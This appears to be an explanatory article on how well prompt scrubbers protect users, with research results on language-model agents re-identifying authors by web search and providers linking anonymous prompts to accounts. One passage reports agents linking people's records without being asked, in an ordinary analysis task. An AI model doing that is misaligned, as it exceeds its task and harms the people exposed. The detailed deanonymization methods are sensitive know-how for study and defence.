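| Personal data, by itself | 38 | 100% | 52.6% |
| Personal data, from context | 25 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Health, religion and similar, by itself | 11 | 100% | 61.4% |
| Health, religion and similar, from context | 10 | 95.0% | 20.0% |
| Trade secrets, by themselves | 39 | 97.6% | 28.8% |
| Trade secrets, from context | 13 | 89.9% | 3.1% |
| Personal data from context, stress test only | 19 | 81.6% | 13.2% |

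The gap is large, but the case counts are small. The headline figure of 89.9% comes from 13 trade secrets. Presidio's 3.1% on the same 13 looks too low, because the paper's breakdown gives it 0% on one case and 11.9% on the other twelve, which averages about 11%. Nearly all the evidence comes from the 52 synthetic and stress-test prompts. The 75 ordinary prompts contained only one sensitive item in total, partly because the researchers had excluded any with real people's data.

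Presidio was also easy to beat, since it wasn't designed to recognise unreleased projects. In one prompt it left the name "OnionAnatomy" untouched but treated part of a line of code as a web address and broke the code. The gateway inferred from mentions of the Tor network that the project dealt with the darknet, and renamed it "DarknetMediaAnalysis". This hides the name but describes the secret project more clearly than the original did.

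### The price in usefulness

Grötzner and Tippe had two people compare the hosted LLM's answers to the original and cleaned prompts, and a third person settled disagreements. They counted a loss as severe if cleaning had destroyed the point of the question, for example when the model refused to answer or gave only generic advice.

| Prompts | Severe loss, gateway | Severe loss, Presidio |
|---|---|---|
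| 75 ordinary | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| 25 synthetic | 28.0% | 16.0% |
| 27 stress test | 14.8% | 40.7% |
| All 127 | 18.1% | 22.0% |

The gateway severely damaged 23 prompts and Presidio 28, a small difference. The gateway's advantage came from the long stories, where Presidio removed too many words. Presidio also made a history question unanswerable by masking "Russians" and "Siberians". For everyday use, the most worrying result is that the gateway ruined 12 of 75 ordinary prompts that had almost nothing to protect.

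On the synthetic prompts, the gateway did worse than Presidio. In one prompt, a user asked about a photo program that wouldn't activate and gave the error code. The gateway treated the program's name as confidential business data and replaced it with an invented one, but kept the code, which was meaningless without the right program. Grötzner and Tippe conclude that strong privacy and a useful answer are incompatible in technical questions like this one. That seems too strong for this example, since the name of a commercial photo program hardly identifies its user.

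The rewriting also took 14 seconds per prompt on average, against 0.03 seconds for Presidio, and cost about two cents.

### Whose estimate is k?

The gateway's k is the model's guess, and nobody checked it against a count of real people. In the stress test, all the gateway's failures with personal data were requests for career advice that included a detailed biography. One described a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular publication record. The model estimated that the description fitted at least five people and left the details in, but the human raters could not agree whether it fitted one person or more than five. If experts who read the text closely can't agree on how many people it fits, the 81.6% shows only that the raters mostly thought the cleaned prompts were safe.

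Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both cleaned the prompts and rated the results, so it could have missed the same detail twice. To guard against this, a human expert also labelled all the prompts, and a second expert reviewed the disagreements. On the original prompts, 42 of the 47 disagreements were only about which label applied, and in three of the other five the model was right and the first expert wrong. Because the second expert reviewed only disagreements, this check would not have caught a detail that both the model and the first expert missed.

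Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted LLM, to stand in for a model on the user's own machine because the three small models they tried in 2025 could not do the job. In one of their tests, on health and similar data recognizable only from context, those models agreed with human labels no better than chance. Newer local models may do better, but anyone who ran the gateway as tested would be sending the raw prompt to Google to protect it from another provider.

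*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on how well models estimate the number of people who fit a text. Annotators used published statistics to work out how many people in the world fitted each of 220 Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. The paper's method, BRANCH, has a model break a text into details, decide which depend on which, estimate the proportion for each, and multiply the proportions. The best version came within a factor of five of the annotators' figure 73% of the time.

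That margin is wide for a threshold of five, because a model's estimate of five would count as correct even if the true number were one or 25. If the country had only a fifth as many practice owners like Dana as the estimate assumed, about 3 other women would fit her blurred prompt instead of 14, and the prompt would fail the gateway's test.

The gateway doesn't use BRANCH. It asks its model to reason about who might fit. When Zheng and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini reason step by step in a similar way, it was right for 48% of the chatbot conversations. In one case it estimated that 2.5 million people fit when only one did. Overestimates are the dangerous errors, because the user sends the prompt believing it is safe. BRANCH overestimated in about 12% of cases, compared with 28% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Running BRANCH five times also helped show when its estimate was unreliable.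 It was right 86% of the time when the five answers were close together and 49% when they varied widely.

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) added a simplified BRANCH to a system where a small local model rewrites a prompt before a hosted model answers it. They tuned the local model's instructions on 166 real chatbot queries in which people had disclosed things about themselves, rewarding good answers and a high estimated k. The k score hardly changed, and it had little relation to how much PII leaked. With one local model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of PII that leaked rose from 35% to 67%, while the k score fell only from 94 to 89 out of 100, which still corresponds to about 49 million people on their scale.

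One likely reason is that the estimator assumes a population of 400 million whenever it lacks the information for an estimate. It would then treat a detail too unusual to appear in any statistics as if everyone shared it, even though that detail may be the one that identifies the author. Li and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They acknowledge that their estimates are not calibrated to real population figures, but argue that treating details as independent tends to make k too low, which errs on the side of privacy. That is true only of details that usually go together. For rare combinations, like the 40-year-old in the retirement community, assuming independence makes k too high.

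Both groups suggest letting the estimator search the web for current facts. The estimator would then have to send some of Dana's details to a search engine before it could decide whether they were safe to send to a hosted LLM.

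## Finding the author of a scrubbed text by web search

Until recently, identifying the author of a scrubbed prompt took a person hours of searching.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006, AOL published three months of search queries from more than 650,000 people. It had replaced each username with a number, so readers could still tell which queries came from the same person. Bloggers searched the file for strange and embarrassing queries. A few argued that the release had harmed nobody's privacy, because no one had yet matched a number to a person.

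Then two New York Times reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, identified user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision nearby, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters compared these clues with phone listings and found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for "numb fingers" and "60 single men". AOL took the file down within days, but people had already made copies, which are still online.

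A scrubber would probably have masked the surname, but the reporters' method does not require it. They read the searches for clues about the person, looked for candidates in a public source, and checked them against the remaining clues. They could also phone Arnold and ask, which someone trying to identify an author in secret cannot do.

### What a search agent does

A search agent reads the scrubbed text and builds a profile of the author from stated or implied details about work, place, age and habits. It searches the web for parts of the profile and reads the results, which may suggest a candidate or a better search. It compares each candidate with the rest of the profile, then either names someone, with a stated level of confidence, or gives up.

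For Dana's scrubbed prompt, searches would easily find large-animal practices and their owners. Comparing those owners with the prompt would be harder, because few of the pages would give an age or mention a divorce.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much careful comparison improves re-identification. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and links from the accounts. A program then had to find each person's account among about 89,000. When it picked the account whose summary was closest in meaning, and discarded matches until 99% of the rest were correct, it found 4.4% of the people. When language models examined the 100 closest accounts and double-checked the best one, it found 45.1% at the same precision. An adapted version of Narayanan and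 Shmatikov's Netflix attack found 0.1%.

Agents can also look into a candidate's private life. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, asked agents intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers. Using only sources that anyone can query online, the agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers' median estimate was that a dossier on them would take a person 30 hours to compile. These agents knew whom they were investigating. Someone starting from Dana's prompt might have to check many of the 1,360 women who own such practices, but agents can now do that work instead of a person.

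### Scientists who described their research

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. A thousand were with people from the general workforce, 125 with scientists and 125 with people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tried to identify scientists from interviews that asked them to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. Li used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for matching publications, gave reasons for and against each, and rated its confidence on a five-step scale. Li compared the interviews with the publications and accepted six of the seven matches that the agent had given its top rating, a quarter of the 24. The paper described in the seventh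 interview was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by much the same team.

A matching paper does not always show which of its authors gave the interview. Some of the six had described a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author. For the others, the agent may have identified only the research team. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

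Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists from the same dataset who had talked about past research. It named 11 people. Two of these matches partly conflicted with the transcripts, and the researchers accepted the other nine, for a hit rate of 27% (9 of 33) and an attacker precision of 82% (9 of 11). Neither study could confirm its matches with the scientists, so both counts depend on the researchers' judgement.

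Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This is reasonable as an answer about consent, but the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted that they lacked confidence in their technical skills.

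### Forum users, film ratings and old searches

To make an agent's answers easier to check, Lermen and colleagues chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarise each person's posts, then removed names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that would lead a search straight to that person. The agent named 251 people and got 226 right, for a hit rate of 67% and an attacker precision of 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

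The summaries still included employers, universities and cities, most of which an NER scrubber would mask. They also drew on everything the person had posted on the forum, far more than a single prompt contains. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their real names to an account are easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the two famous datasets of 2006. For the Netflix test, they drew 1,000 subscribers at random and gave the attacker a few of one subscriber's ratings, from which it had to find that subscriber's record. The stars were sometimes off by one and the dates by up to 21 days. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method.

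The comparison slightly favors GPT-5, because the original method's 56.0% comes from a version that tolerated date errors of only 14 days. With a tolerance of 21 days, the original method reached 60.2%. Claude 4.5 found only 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time. The full file Netflix published had 480 times as many records as the test used, so two ratings would be much weaker evidence there. The agents reduced the expertise required, since they needed only a plain description of the task and no specially designed matching program.

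For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues discarded search histories in which people had typed their own names, the kind of clue that had exposed Thelma Arnold. From the rest they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Some had searched for business matters that appeared in public registries. Others had mentioned an unusual project title or a competition that also appeared online. Because Ko and colleagues picked promising histories, the 25% success rate is not an estimate for all AOL users, but it shows that an agent can identify some people whose search histories don't include their names.

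Ko and colleagues ran the closest test to re-identifying the author of scrubbed prompts, using real ChatGPT conversations. They started with 1,916 sessions from at most 12 possible users in their own group and had GPT-5 select 30 relevant to privacy. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 sessions together to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified one person, whom the researchers recognised as a member of the group.

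In that case, a rough location and an affiliation gave the agent a broad set of candidates. The person's role and research topic narrowed it to one group or field, and remarks about publications left only a few people. The agent then identified the person by comparing events mentioned in the chats with public career histories. For most of the other conversations, it could narrow the search only to a broad group of people.

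One match in 30 conversations does not mean that one user in 30 is at risk, because the researchers did not know how many people had written them and the agent could combine clues from several conversations. The users also belonged to a research group, and their publications and career histories are easy to find online.

Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents link records when nobody asks them to. Their InferLink benchmark gives an agent two small invented tables, one of identified people and one anonymous, with exactly one person in common. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the figures rose to 92% and 85%.

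An instruction to protect anonymity cut these rates to 7% or less, but also made Claude 4.5 worse at legitimate parts of the work. Each table had only ten rows, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how often agents would succeed with real data. It does suggest that an employee could learn who wrote a scrubbed text without trying to.

### Interviews with known subjects

Li then ran a larger test with Jianing Wen in which the correct identities were known (*AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li, 2026). They began with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model collected facts about each person from those pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote a fictional interview with each person about AI at work, modeled on Anthropic's interviews and including the facts where they fitted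 naturally.

The model had instructions to describe employers and publications without naming them, as in "the hospital I work at". Two other models flagged possible slips, reviewers corrected them, and all personal names were removed. About half of the collected facts remained in the interviews, and nearly half of those appeared in the first answer, where interviewees explained what they do. When 30 volunteers tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

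Wen and Li ran 15 model setups on the interviews and told each to identify the speaker. They removed r/IAmA pages from the search results to keep the models from finding the original post. A setup could name several people for one interview, and Wen and Li counted a hit if any of them was right. The five best setups had hit rates between 47.0% and 48.3%, and the fastest of them averaged 41 seconds per interview. Two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

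With web search switched off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. Even with search on, Kimi K3 often put the right name into its first query, so it was using the web to confirm a guess. Cutting an agent off from the web would therefore protect only some of these people.

This result probably applies less to the average user than to the people in the test. They had all introduced themselves on a public forum, and although Wen and Li kept r/IAmA out of the search results, the models may well have seen the original posts in training. A model would have learned much less about a veterinary practice with a small website.

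For everyone else, the agent has to find a page that names the speaker. When the speaker's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified the speaker 91% of the time, but even the best setup retrieved such a page for only 53% of the interviews. Pages about some occupations are easier to find than others. The hit rate was 51% for professors and 6% for actors, counting only confident answers and averaging over all the setups. A professor's university, research area and publications appear together on public pages and usually fit one person, while many actors share the credits of a film.

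The confidence ratings also helped separate right names from wrong ones. The six strongest setups listed many candidates, and only 18% to 45% of the names were right, but 89% to 97% of those marked as high or very high confidence were. An attacker could run such an agent on thousands of texts, keep only the names with those ratings and have a short list that is mostly correct. The ratings are not equally reliable in every model, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 97% of the names it rated "very high" and only 44% of those it rated "high", so an attacker would first have to test the model on people whose identities are known.

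### What masking changed

Wen and Li then tried five defences on 143 of the interviews. The first masked named entities with Presidio, and the second also paraphrased the result. In the third, a language model with a list of the true facts about each speaker replaced those facts with plausible false ones. For the last two, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on records of earlier attacks to mark identifying phrases, which were then either deleted or paraphrased.

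| Version of the interview | Characters changed | Mean hit rate, 12 setups | Hit rate of the best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Marked phrases paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Marked phrases deleted | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True facts replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

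After scrubbing with Presidio, at least one setup still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3 alone reached the same figure, so the other eleven setups apparently identified nobody it had missed. The failure of weaker models does little to protect an author if the attacker can use one strong model.

Presidio changed so little because there was little for it to find. Ordinary wording, such as a role described together with a project and a time period, identified the speakers. For example, one invented speaker is a travel writer who now lives in Canada, works mostly from home and turns memories of old trips into stories. Presidio could mask "Canada", but the other details are not named entities.

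The 143 interviews were easy cases. Wen and Li drew them only from interviews that at least one setup had already solved, and the sample leaned towards those that many setups had solved. The best setups identified over 95% of the sample but under half of the full collection. The interviews had also lost their direct identifiers before Presidio processed them, so the drop from 75.1% to 62.0% is closer to a measure of the protection a scrubber adds once the names are gone than of what masking does for a raw prompt.

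Paraphrasing helped more than masking, but the strongest models still identified about two-thirds of the speakers, because a reworded biography describes the same person. Replacing true facts with false ones worked better and kept every setup from identifying the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. It failed on the rest partly because some passages still contained the original facts. Several reasoning models also detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors, and kept the candidate who matched the other details.

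False details have drawbacks that the character count doesn't measure. An answer based on them may be wrong, as with the Arizona address that became one in Washington. They could also lead an attacker to the wrong person. When the right name was in the search results but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases. Work by other researchers, including *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tests rewriting defences against search agents in more detail and measures how much usefulness is lost.

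Wen and Li also left the text unchanged and told the agents not to identify anyone. That lowered the mean hit rate to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. But Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting still identified about half of the speakers, and some models found the name but refused to give it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name, yet the name was in its search results for 62% of the interviews, and it usually described the evidence. A prompt's author does not control this defence, because whoever runs the agent writes its instructions.

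### How many people an agent could find

Nearly all of these hit rates come from people whom the researchers had reason to think an agent could find.

| Texts | How the researchers chose them | Correctly identified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News histories | User had linked a LinkedIn profile | 67% | Lermen and colleagues |
| 25 Reddit histories, academic forums | Username gave the real name | 52% | Lermen and colleagues |
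| 36 Reddit histories, careers forum | User had posted a LinkedIn profile | 25% | Lermen and colleagues |
| 24 scientists' interviews | Mentioned published work | 25% | Li |
| 40 AOL search histories | Repeated places, jobs or interests | 25% | Ko and colleagues |
| 822 invented interviews | Speaker had public web pages | 47–48% (best setups) | Wen and Li |
| 1,250 real interviews | All of them | 3.4% | Wen and Li |

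The last row comes from a preliminary study in which Wen and Li ran an agent on every interview that Anthropic had published and found 43 people whose identities they considered verified. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that another team applied Li's method to the same 1,250 interviews and kept 53, or 4.2%. That count includes cases where the agent found only a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

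Low base rates also make an attacker's guesses less reliable. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of authors whom the attacker could in principle find, h the hit rate among them, and w the share of them for whom the attacker names the wrong person. Let f be the share of the other authors, the ones nobody could find, for whom the attacker names someone anyway. Then:

attacker precision = πh / (πh + πw + (1 − π)f)

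In the Hacker News test every user was findable, so π was 1. With h at 66.9% and w at 7.4%, the formula gives the reported 90%. If only 5% of authors were findable and the agent also named a wrong person for 7.4% of the rest, attacker precision would fall to 31%, and about two out of three people named would not have written the text. If the agent named someone for only 1% of the unfindable authors, attacker precision would be 72%.

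Lermen and colleagues argue that attackers can cope with this by accepting only their most confident matches. In a separate test, they split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later half and had models match the halves. They report that the attack could still find about 9% of findable users at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 were findable. The test is too small to support that claim. To reach that precision, the attack must wrongly match no more than about one in a million unfindable users, and the test included only 5,000 of them. Even if the attack made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be hundreds of times that limit.

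The real interviews give a rough idea of how reliable confident guesses are. Wen and Li's agent confidently named an individual in 61 interviews, and in 11 more when they repeated some of the runs. They then ran the agent up to four times on each of these 72 interviews and accepted a match only if the same person came up at least three times. Only 42 (58%) passed. The 43rd match came from a second method. Some of the other 30 may have been correct, and an agent can repeat a mistake, but 58% is well below the 89% to 97% that the strongest setups achieved on people known to be findable. The agent also used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini.

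For the same reason, 3.4% is probably too low for a determined attacker today. On the 143 selected interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the speakers, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The web also keeps growing, and Li points out that scientists whose papers were still under review will become easier to identify once the papers appear. A scrubbed prompt that nobody can trace this year may therefore become traceable while it is still stored in a log.

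### Which prompts resemble which dataset

Prompts about a specific piece of professional work are the most exposed. A scientist who asks for help with an abstract, or an applicant who pastes in a career summary, reveals much the same information as the interviewed scientists and the AgentDoxx speakers did. Masking the name and the university leaves the topic, the method and the order of events, all of which a public page may list under the author's name.

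Routine requests are much harder to trace to a person. Ko and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the sessions relevant to privacy from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, leaving out those that were mostly debugging or grammar correction, and it picked only 30. The Reddit users on the careers forum were harder to find than the academics because many had discussed software in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project. Someone who asks why a line of code fails has usually revealed much less than those users did.

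The length of the record matters as well as its subject. Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in a large film forum with their comments in smaller ones. At 90% precision, the attack correctly matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The AOL and Hacker News results also come from long histories, so they are a better guide to the risk when someone can link a prompt to the rest of an account than to the risk from a single prompt.

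None of these datasets covers prompts about illness, divorce or debt very well. The interviews were about work, and the forum users knew they were writing in public. The 30 masked ChatGPT conversations come closest, but for most of them the search only narrowed the author down to a group of people.

A stranger's search agent would probably also fail to identify Dana from her prompt alone. The κ of 0.85 applies to an attacker who could look up every owner's age and divorce, but a search agent would find few pages that mention either. With her county masked, it would not know which local newspaper or court to search first. She would be easier to identify if she had added that her practice is the only one in the state with a mobile surgery for alpacas. A scrubber would leave that in, and practices often put such details on their home pages, next to the owner's name.

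## What the provider and its plugins can link

To identify Dana, a stranger would have to find out which practice owners divorced last spring, and few web pages would help. The company that runs the model may already have her name, her card details and everything she has typed into the chatbot before. Recipients can therefore work out different things from the same scrubbed prompt, depending on the auxiliary information they hold.

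| Who receives Dana's scrubbed text | Auxiliary information they hold |
|---|---|
| The provider, through her own account | Her name, payment details and past conversations |
| The provider, through her clinic's company account | The clinic's name and address |
| The provider, through an anonymising proxy | An archive of other conversations, perhaps including hers |
| A booking plugin | The name and phone number it needs for the booking, and its own customer records |
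| Lawyers who read chat logs in a lawsuit | Whatever they can look up within the limits the court sets |

### Prompts sent from a named account

According to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), providers now often require people to register under their real identities to use every feature. If Dana subscribes in her own name, the anonymity set of every prompt she sends contains only her. The κ of 0.85 was the chance that a reader choosing among all Americans would make a correct match, but her provider already knows who she is. Masking "Dana Whitlow" therefore hides nothing from the provider, and masking the county hides little because her billing address probably includes it.

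The provider learned who she was when she signed up. The prompt adds attribute disclosure, since the provider can now connect her name to her divorce, her treatment for alcohol dependence and a letter from the state board.

Masking can still protect people other than the account holder, but it protects them less the more closely the rest of the text ties them to the account holder. If Dana, the account holder, mentions that a client, Rosa Penn, complained to the board, a scrubber that changes the name to PERSON_2 keeps it from the provider, which may have no other way to learn who complained. Masking the name in "my ex-husband, Colin" protects him much less, because the provider knows who Dana is and a marriage record would name him.

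Masking also protects Dana from anyone who later reads the prompt without the account details, such as an engineer who opens a debugging log. Like a stranger, that reader would have only the details left in the prompt to identify Dana.

A company account falls between the two. When Dana's clinic sends her intake note to a hosted LLM, the provider doesn't know which patient the note describes, but it knows which clinic sent it. Most patients live near their clinic, so the provider can roughly infer the county that the scrubber masked, which brings κ back above 0.99.

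The account's administrators may also be able to read prompts. In 2024, Chong and colleagues, who developed Casper, found that OpenAI's privacy policy listed business account administrators among those who might receive users' data. An employee who asks about a divorce or an illness on a work account would be easy for an employer to recognise, because the employer only has to choose among its own staff.

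### Guessing what the prompt leaves out

A provider can also estimate facts about a user that the user's text doesn't state, which is called attribute inference. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Staab and colleagues had language models guess the location, income, sex and other attributes of Reddit users from their ordinary posts. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne.

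A scrubber has nothing to mask in a sentence like that. It might mask "Melbourne" elsewhere in the text, but a reader could then fill in the blank. Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) tested how often this works in *BodhiPromptShield*. They removed sensitive values from text with their strongest detector, then gave an attacking model the remaining text and four possible values of the same kind for each blank. The model picked the right value 64% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Models with more than eight times the capacity did hardly better, which suggests that the remaining text limited the guesses more than the model's ability did.

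A real reader would not have four options to choose from, so 64% overstates how often someone could fill in a blank. Ma and colleagues also asked a person to read scrubbed text and judge whether it still revealed a given sensitive fact. The person always answered yes for unscrubbed text, compared with 9 of 17 facts after Presidio and 7 of 17 after a Casper-style scrubber. The lowest figure, 4 of 17, came from a crude detector that also deleted between 30% and 40% of the harmless text. With 17 facts per method, the ranking is only approximate.

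The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about automated privacy scores. A language model's answers to the same question matched the person's barely more often than chance would predict. By the model's ratings, a reader could learn 81% of the facts, compared with 58% by the person's. The 74% that Xin and colleagues reported for Azure's scrubber also rests on a language model's ratings. Their model had an easier task, comparing claims with a record instead of judging what a reader might infer, but its ratings could also be too high.

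A provider that already knows Dana's name can add guesses like these to a profile of her. It could estimate her income from the practice and guess from the letter and the treatment together that her licence is at risk. Masking her name in the prompt does not prevent either guess.

### Hiding the account behind a proxy

Dana could send the prompt through an anonymising proxy instead of from her own account. The proxy relays users' prompts to the provider and removes details such as their network addresses. Users buy credit from the proxy, sometimes anonymously, and the provider sees only the text.

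The provider can still compare that text with conversations it already holds under people's names. Pham and colleagues, whose first author also led the tests on unusual names, built a benchmark, PromptAnonBench, to find out how well this works. It contains more than 175,000 real conversations from two collections:

- WildChat has 172,509 conversations between 25,357 users and OpenAI's models. The benchmark treats each combination of network address and browser settings as one user.
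- SWE-Chat has 3,989 conversations between 146 users and coding agents, mainly Claude Code.

Both collections had already gone through a PII filter. Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the coding conversations. They kept only what the users typed, usually about 50 words per conversation.

The researchers sorted each collection by date, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous, and gave the attacker some or all of the earlier conversations with their owners' identities. This imitates a group of users who all switch to a proxy on the same day. An embedding model then turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. In the simplest attack, a program finds the earlier conversation closest to each anonymous one and names the earlier conversation's owner, unless the match is too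 weak.

The attack's match threshold is adjustable, so the results are given as two rates. The hit rate is the share of people in the archive who had at least one anonymous conversation linked to the right account. The false acceptance rate is the share of people not in the archive who had at least one conversation wrongly assigned to somebody.

At a 10% false acceptance rate, the attack linked 50–75% of the coding users and up to 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing linked at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the WildChat users.

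The coding figure comes from only about 30 people, so the attack linked roughly 15 to 22 of them. The whole collection has 146 users, which left few wrong accounts for the attacker to confuse them with. The coders also had more conversations, 27 on average against 7 in WildChat, and a person counts as linked if any one of their conversations is linked. If each conversation had a 3% chance of being linked, someone with five conversations would count as linked 14% of the time, and someone with 20 would count as linked 46% of the time. A developer may also return to the same project for weeks, and removing the project's name does not change what it is about.

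WildChat is the better guide to a provider with a large customer base, although even 25,000 users is far fewer than the number of people with chatbot accounts. More accounts mean more lookalikes, as the scaling law of Rocher and colleagues would predict. But providers may hold years of conversations for each account, and they know which account wrote each message. In WildChat, someone who changes networks is counted as a new user, so the benchmark may score some correct links as mistakes.

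A 10% false acceptance rate can make a large share of the links wrong. Suppose a proxy has 1,000 users, and half of them have an older account with the provider. At WildChat's rates, the attack would correctly link 50 of those 500 people to their accounts, and would wrongly link 50 of the other 500 to someone else's. At most half of its links would be correct. At a hit rate of 60%, which is in the range for the coders, up to 86% would be correct. A provider choosing advertisements might accept such errors, but one answering a police request should not.

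Matching became harder when the archive was older, though it still worked far better than guessing. In one case the attack linked two WildChat conversations written five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates. A larger archive did not always help, because it also added more accounts that could be mistaken for the right one. Lermen and colleagues got much better results by having language models examine the closest matches, but preliminary attempts to do the same on PromptAnonBench have so far done no better than the simpler attacks.

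Three defences hardly changed the share of users whom the attack linked:

- StyleRemix rewrote every message in a formal style.
- The scrubber of OpenAnonymity, a proxy service, used a large language model to replace names, employers, places and projects with placeholders. It also removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitalisation.
- PromptEmbad, which Pham and colleagues designed themselves, added a message to each conversation to convince the embedding model that the subject was something else, such as beekeeping.

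A fourth method, which has a mathematical privacy guarantee, replaced words one at a time with randomly chosen alternatives. This made the conversations unintelligible, but the attack still linked 40–50% of the coding users.

Pham and colleagues point out that a defence has to work on every conversation a person sends, because one link is enough to identify the person. Rewriting the style leaves the subject unchanged, and embeddings mostly capture meaning. The OpenAnonymity scrubber kept nearly all of each conversation's usefulness, scoring about 4.8 out of 5 on average when a language model compared the original and scrubbed versions. Preserving the meaning is good for the user, but it also explains why the scrubber did so little against this attack.

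Even without an archive, a provider can try to sort anonymous conversations by author. Pham and colleagues scored such groupings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for groups that contain only one author's conversations. Standard grouping methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and simple baselines such as random groups scored between 0.1 and 0.3. PromptEmbad lowered these scores more than the other defences did.

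Suppose Dana has asked about cattle vaccines and her practice's payroll from her own account, and then uses a proxy for the board's letter. The scrubber masks her name and county but leaves the mention of a large-animal practice, which few other accounts discuss. If the provider had also grouped the letter with another of her anonymous prompts, matching either one to her account would expose both. She would be safer if she had used the proxy from the start, because the provider would have no history under her name to compare with the letter. Pham and colleagues ran these attacks on public data, so their results show what a provider could do with its archive but aren't evidence that any provider does it.

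### What a plugin receives

A proxy cannot hide a user's identity from a service that requires it. If Dana asks a chatbot to book an appointment with a lawyer, the booking plugin needs her name and phone number, so the scrubber has to restore both before the plugin can use them.

Chong and colleagues surveyed the privacy policies of eleven early ChatGPT plugins in 2024, including those of Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Shopify. Only three of the eleven policies mentioned language models or chatbots. Expedia's did not mention prompts, although it covered data that enables a booking. All eleven policies allowed the service to share user data with affiliates, partners or suppliers, so a detail typed into ChatGPT could pass through the plugin's service to another company. Chong and colleagues did not check what the plugins actually sent or stored.

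They were sceptical that requiring a privacy policy would solve the problem, because of experience with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. A 2021 study found that only 24.2% of Alexa's third-party extensions linked to a privacy policy, and about 23.3% of the policies did not fully disclose the types of data covered by the permissions the extension requested.

*BodhiPromptShield* measures how far personal details spread inside an agent, a language model that searches documents, keeps notes and calls other services. In Ma and colleagues' example, an expenses assistant reads an invoice, searches for the company's policy, writes a plan into its memory and submits a claim. The invoice number can end up in the search query, the memory and the log of the expenses service.

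In one experiment, researchers ran 300 synthetic documents with marked identifiers through a simple simulated agent. Without scrubbing, 49% of the identifiers appeared in the agent's search query, 75% in its call to an outside tool and all of them in its memory, because the agent copied nearly the whole text there. Scrubbing the text first reduced all three shares, since the agent could copy only what remained, but the results depended heavily on the detector and the text.

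| Scrubber | Identifiers left, 300 synthetic documents | Identifiers left, 493 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Presidio | 52% | 9% |
| Casper-style | 47% | 1% |
| Ma and colleagues' trained detector | 7% | 2% |

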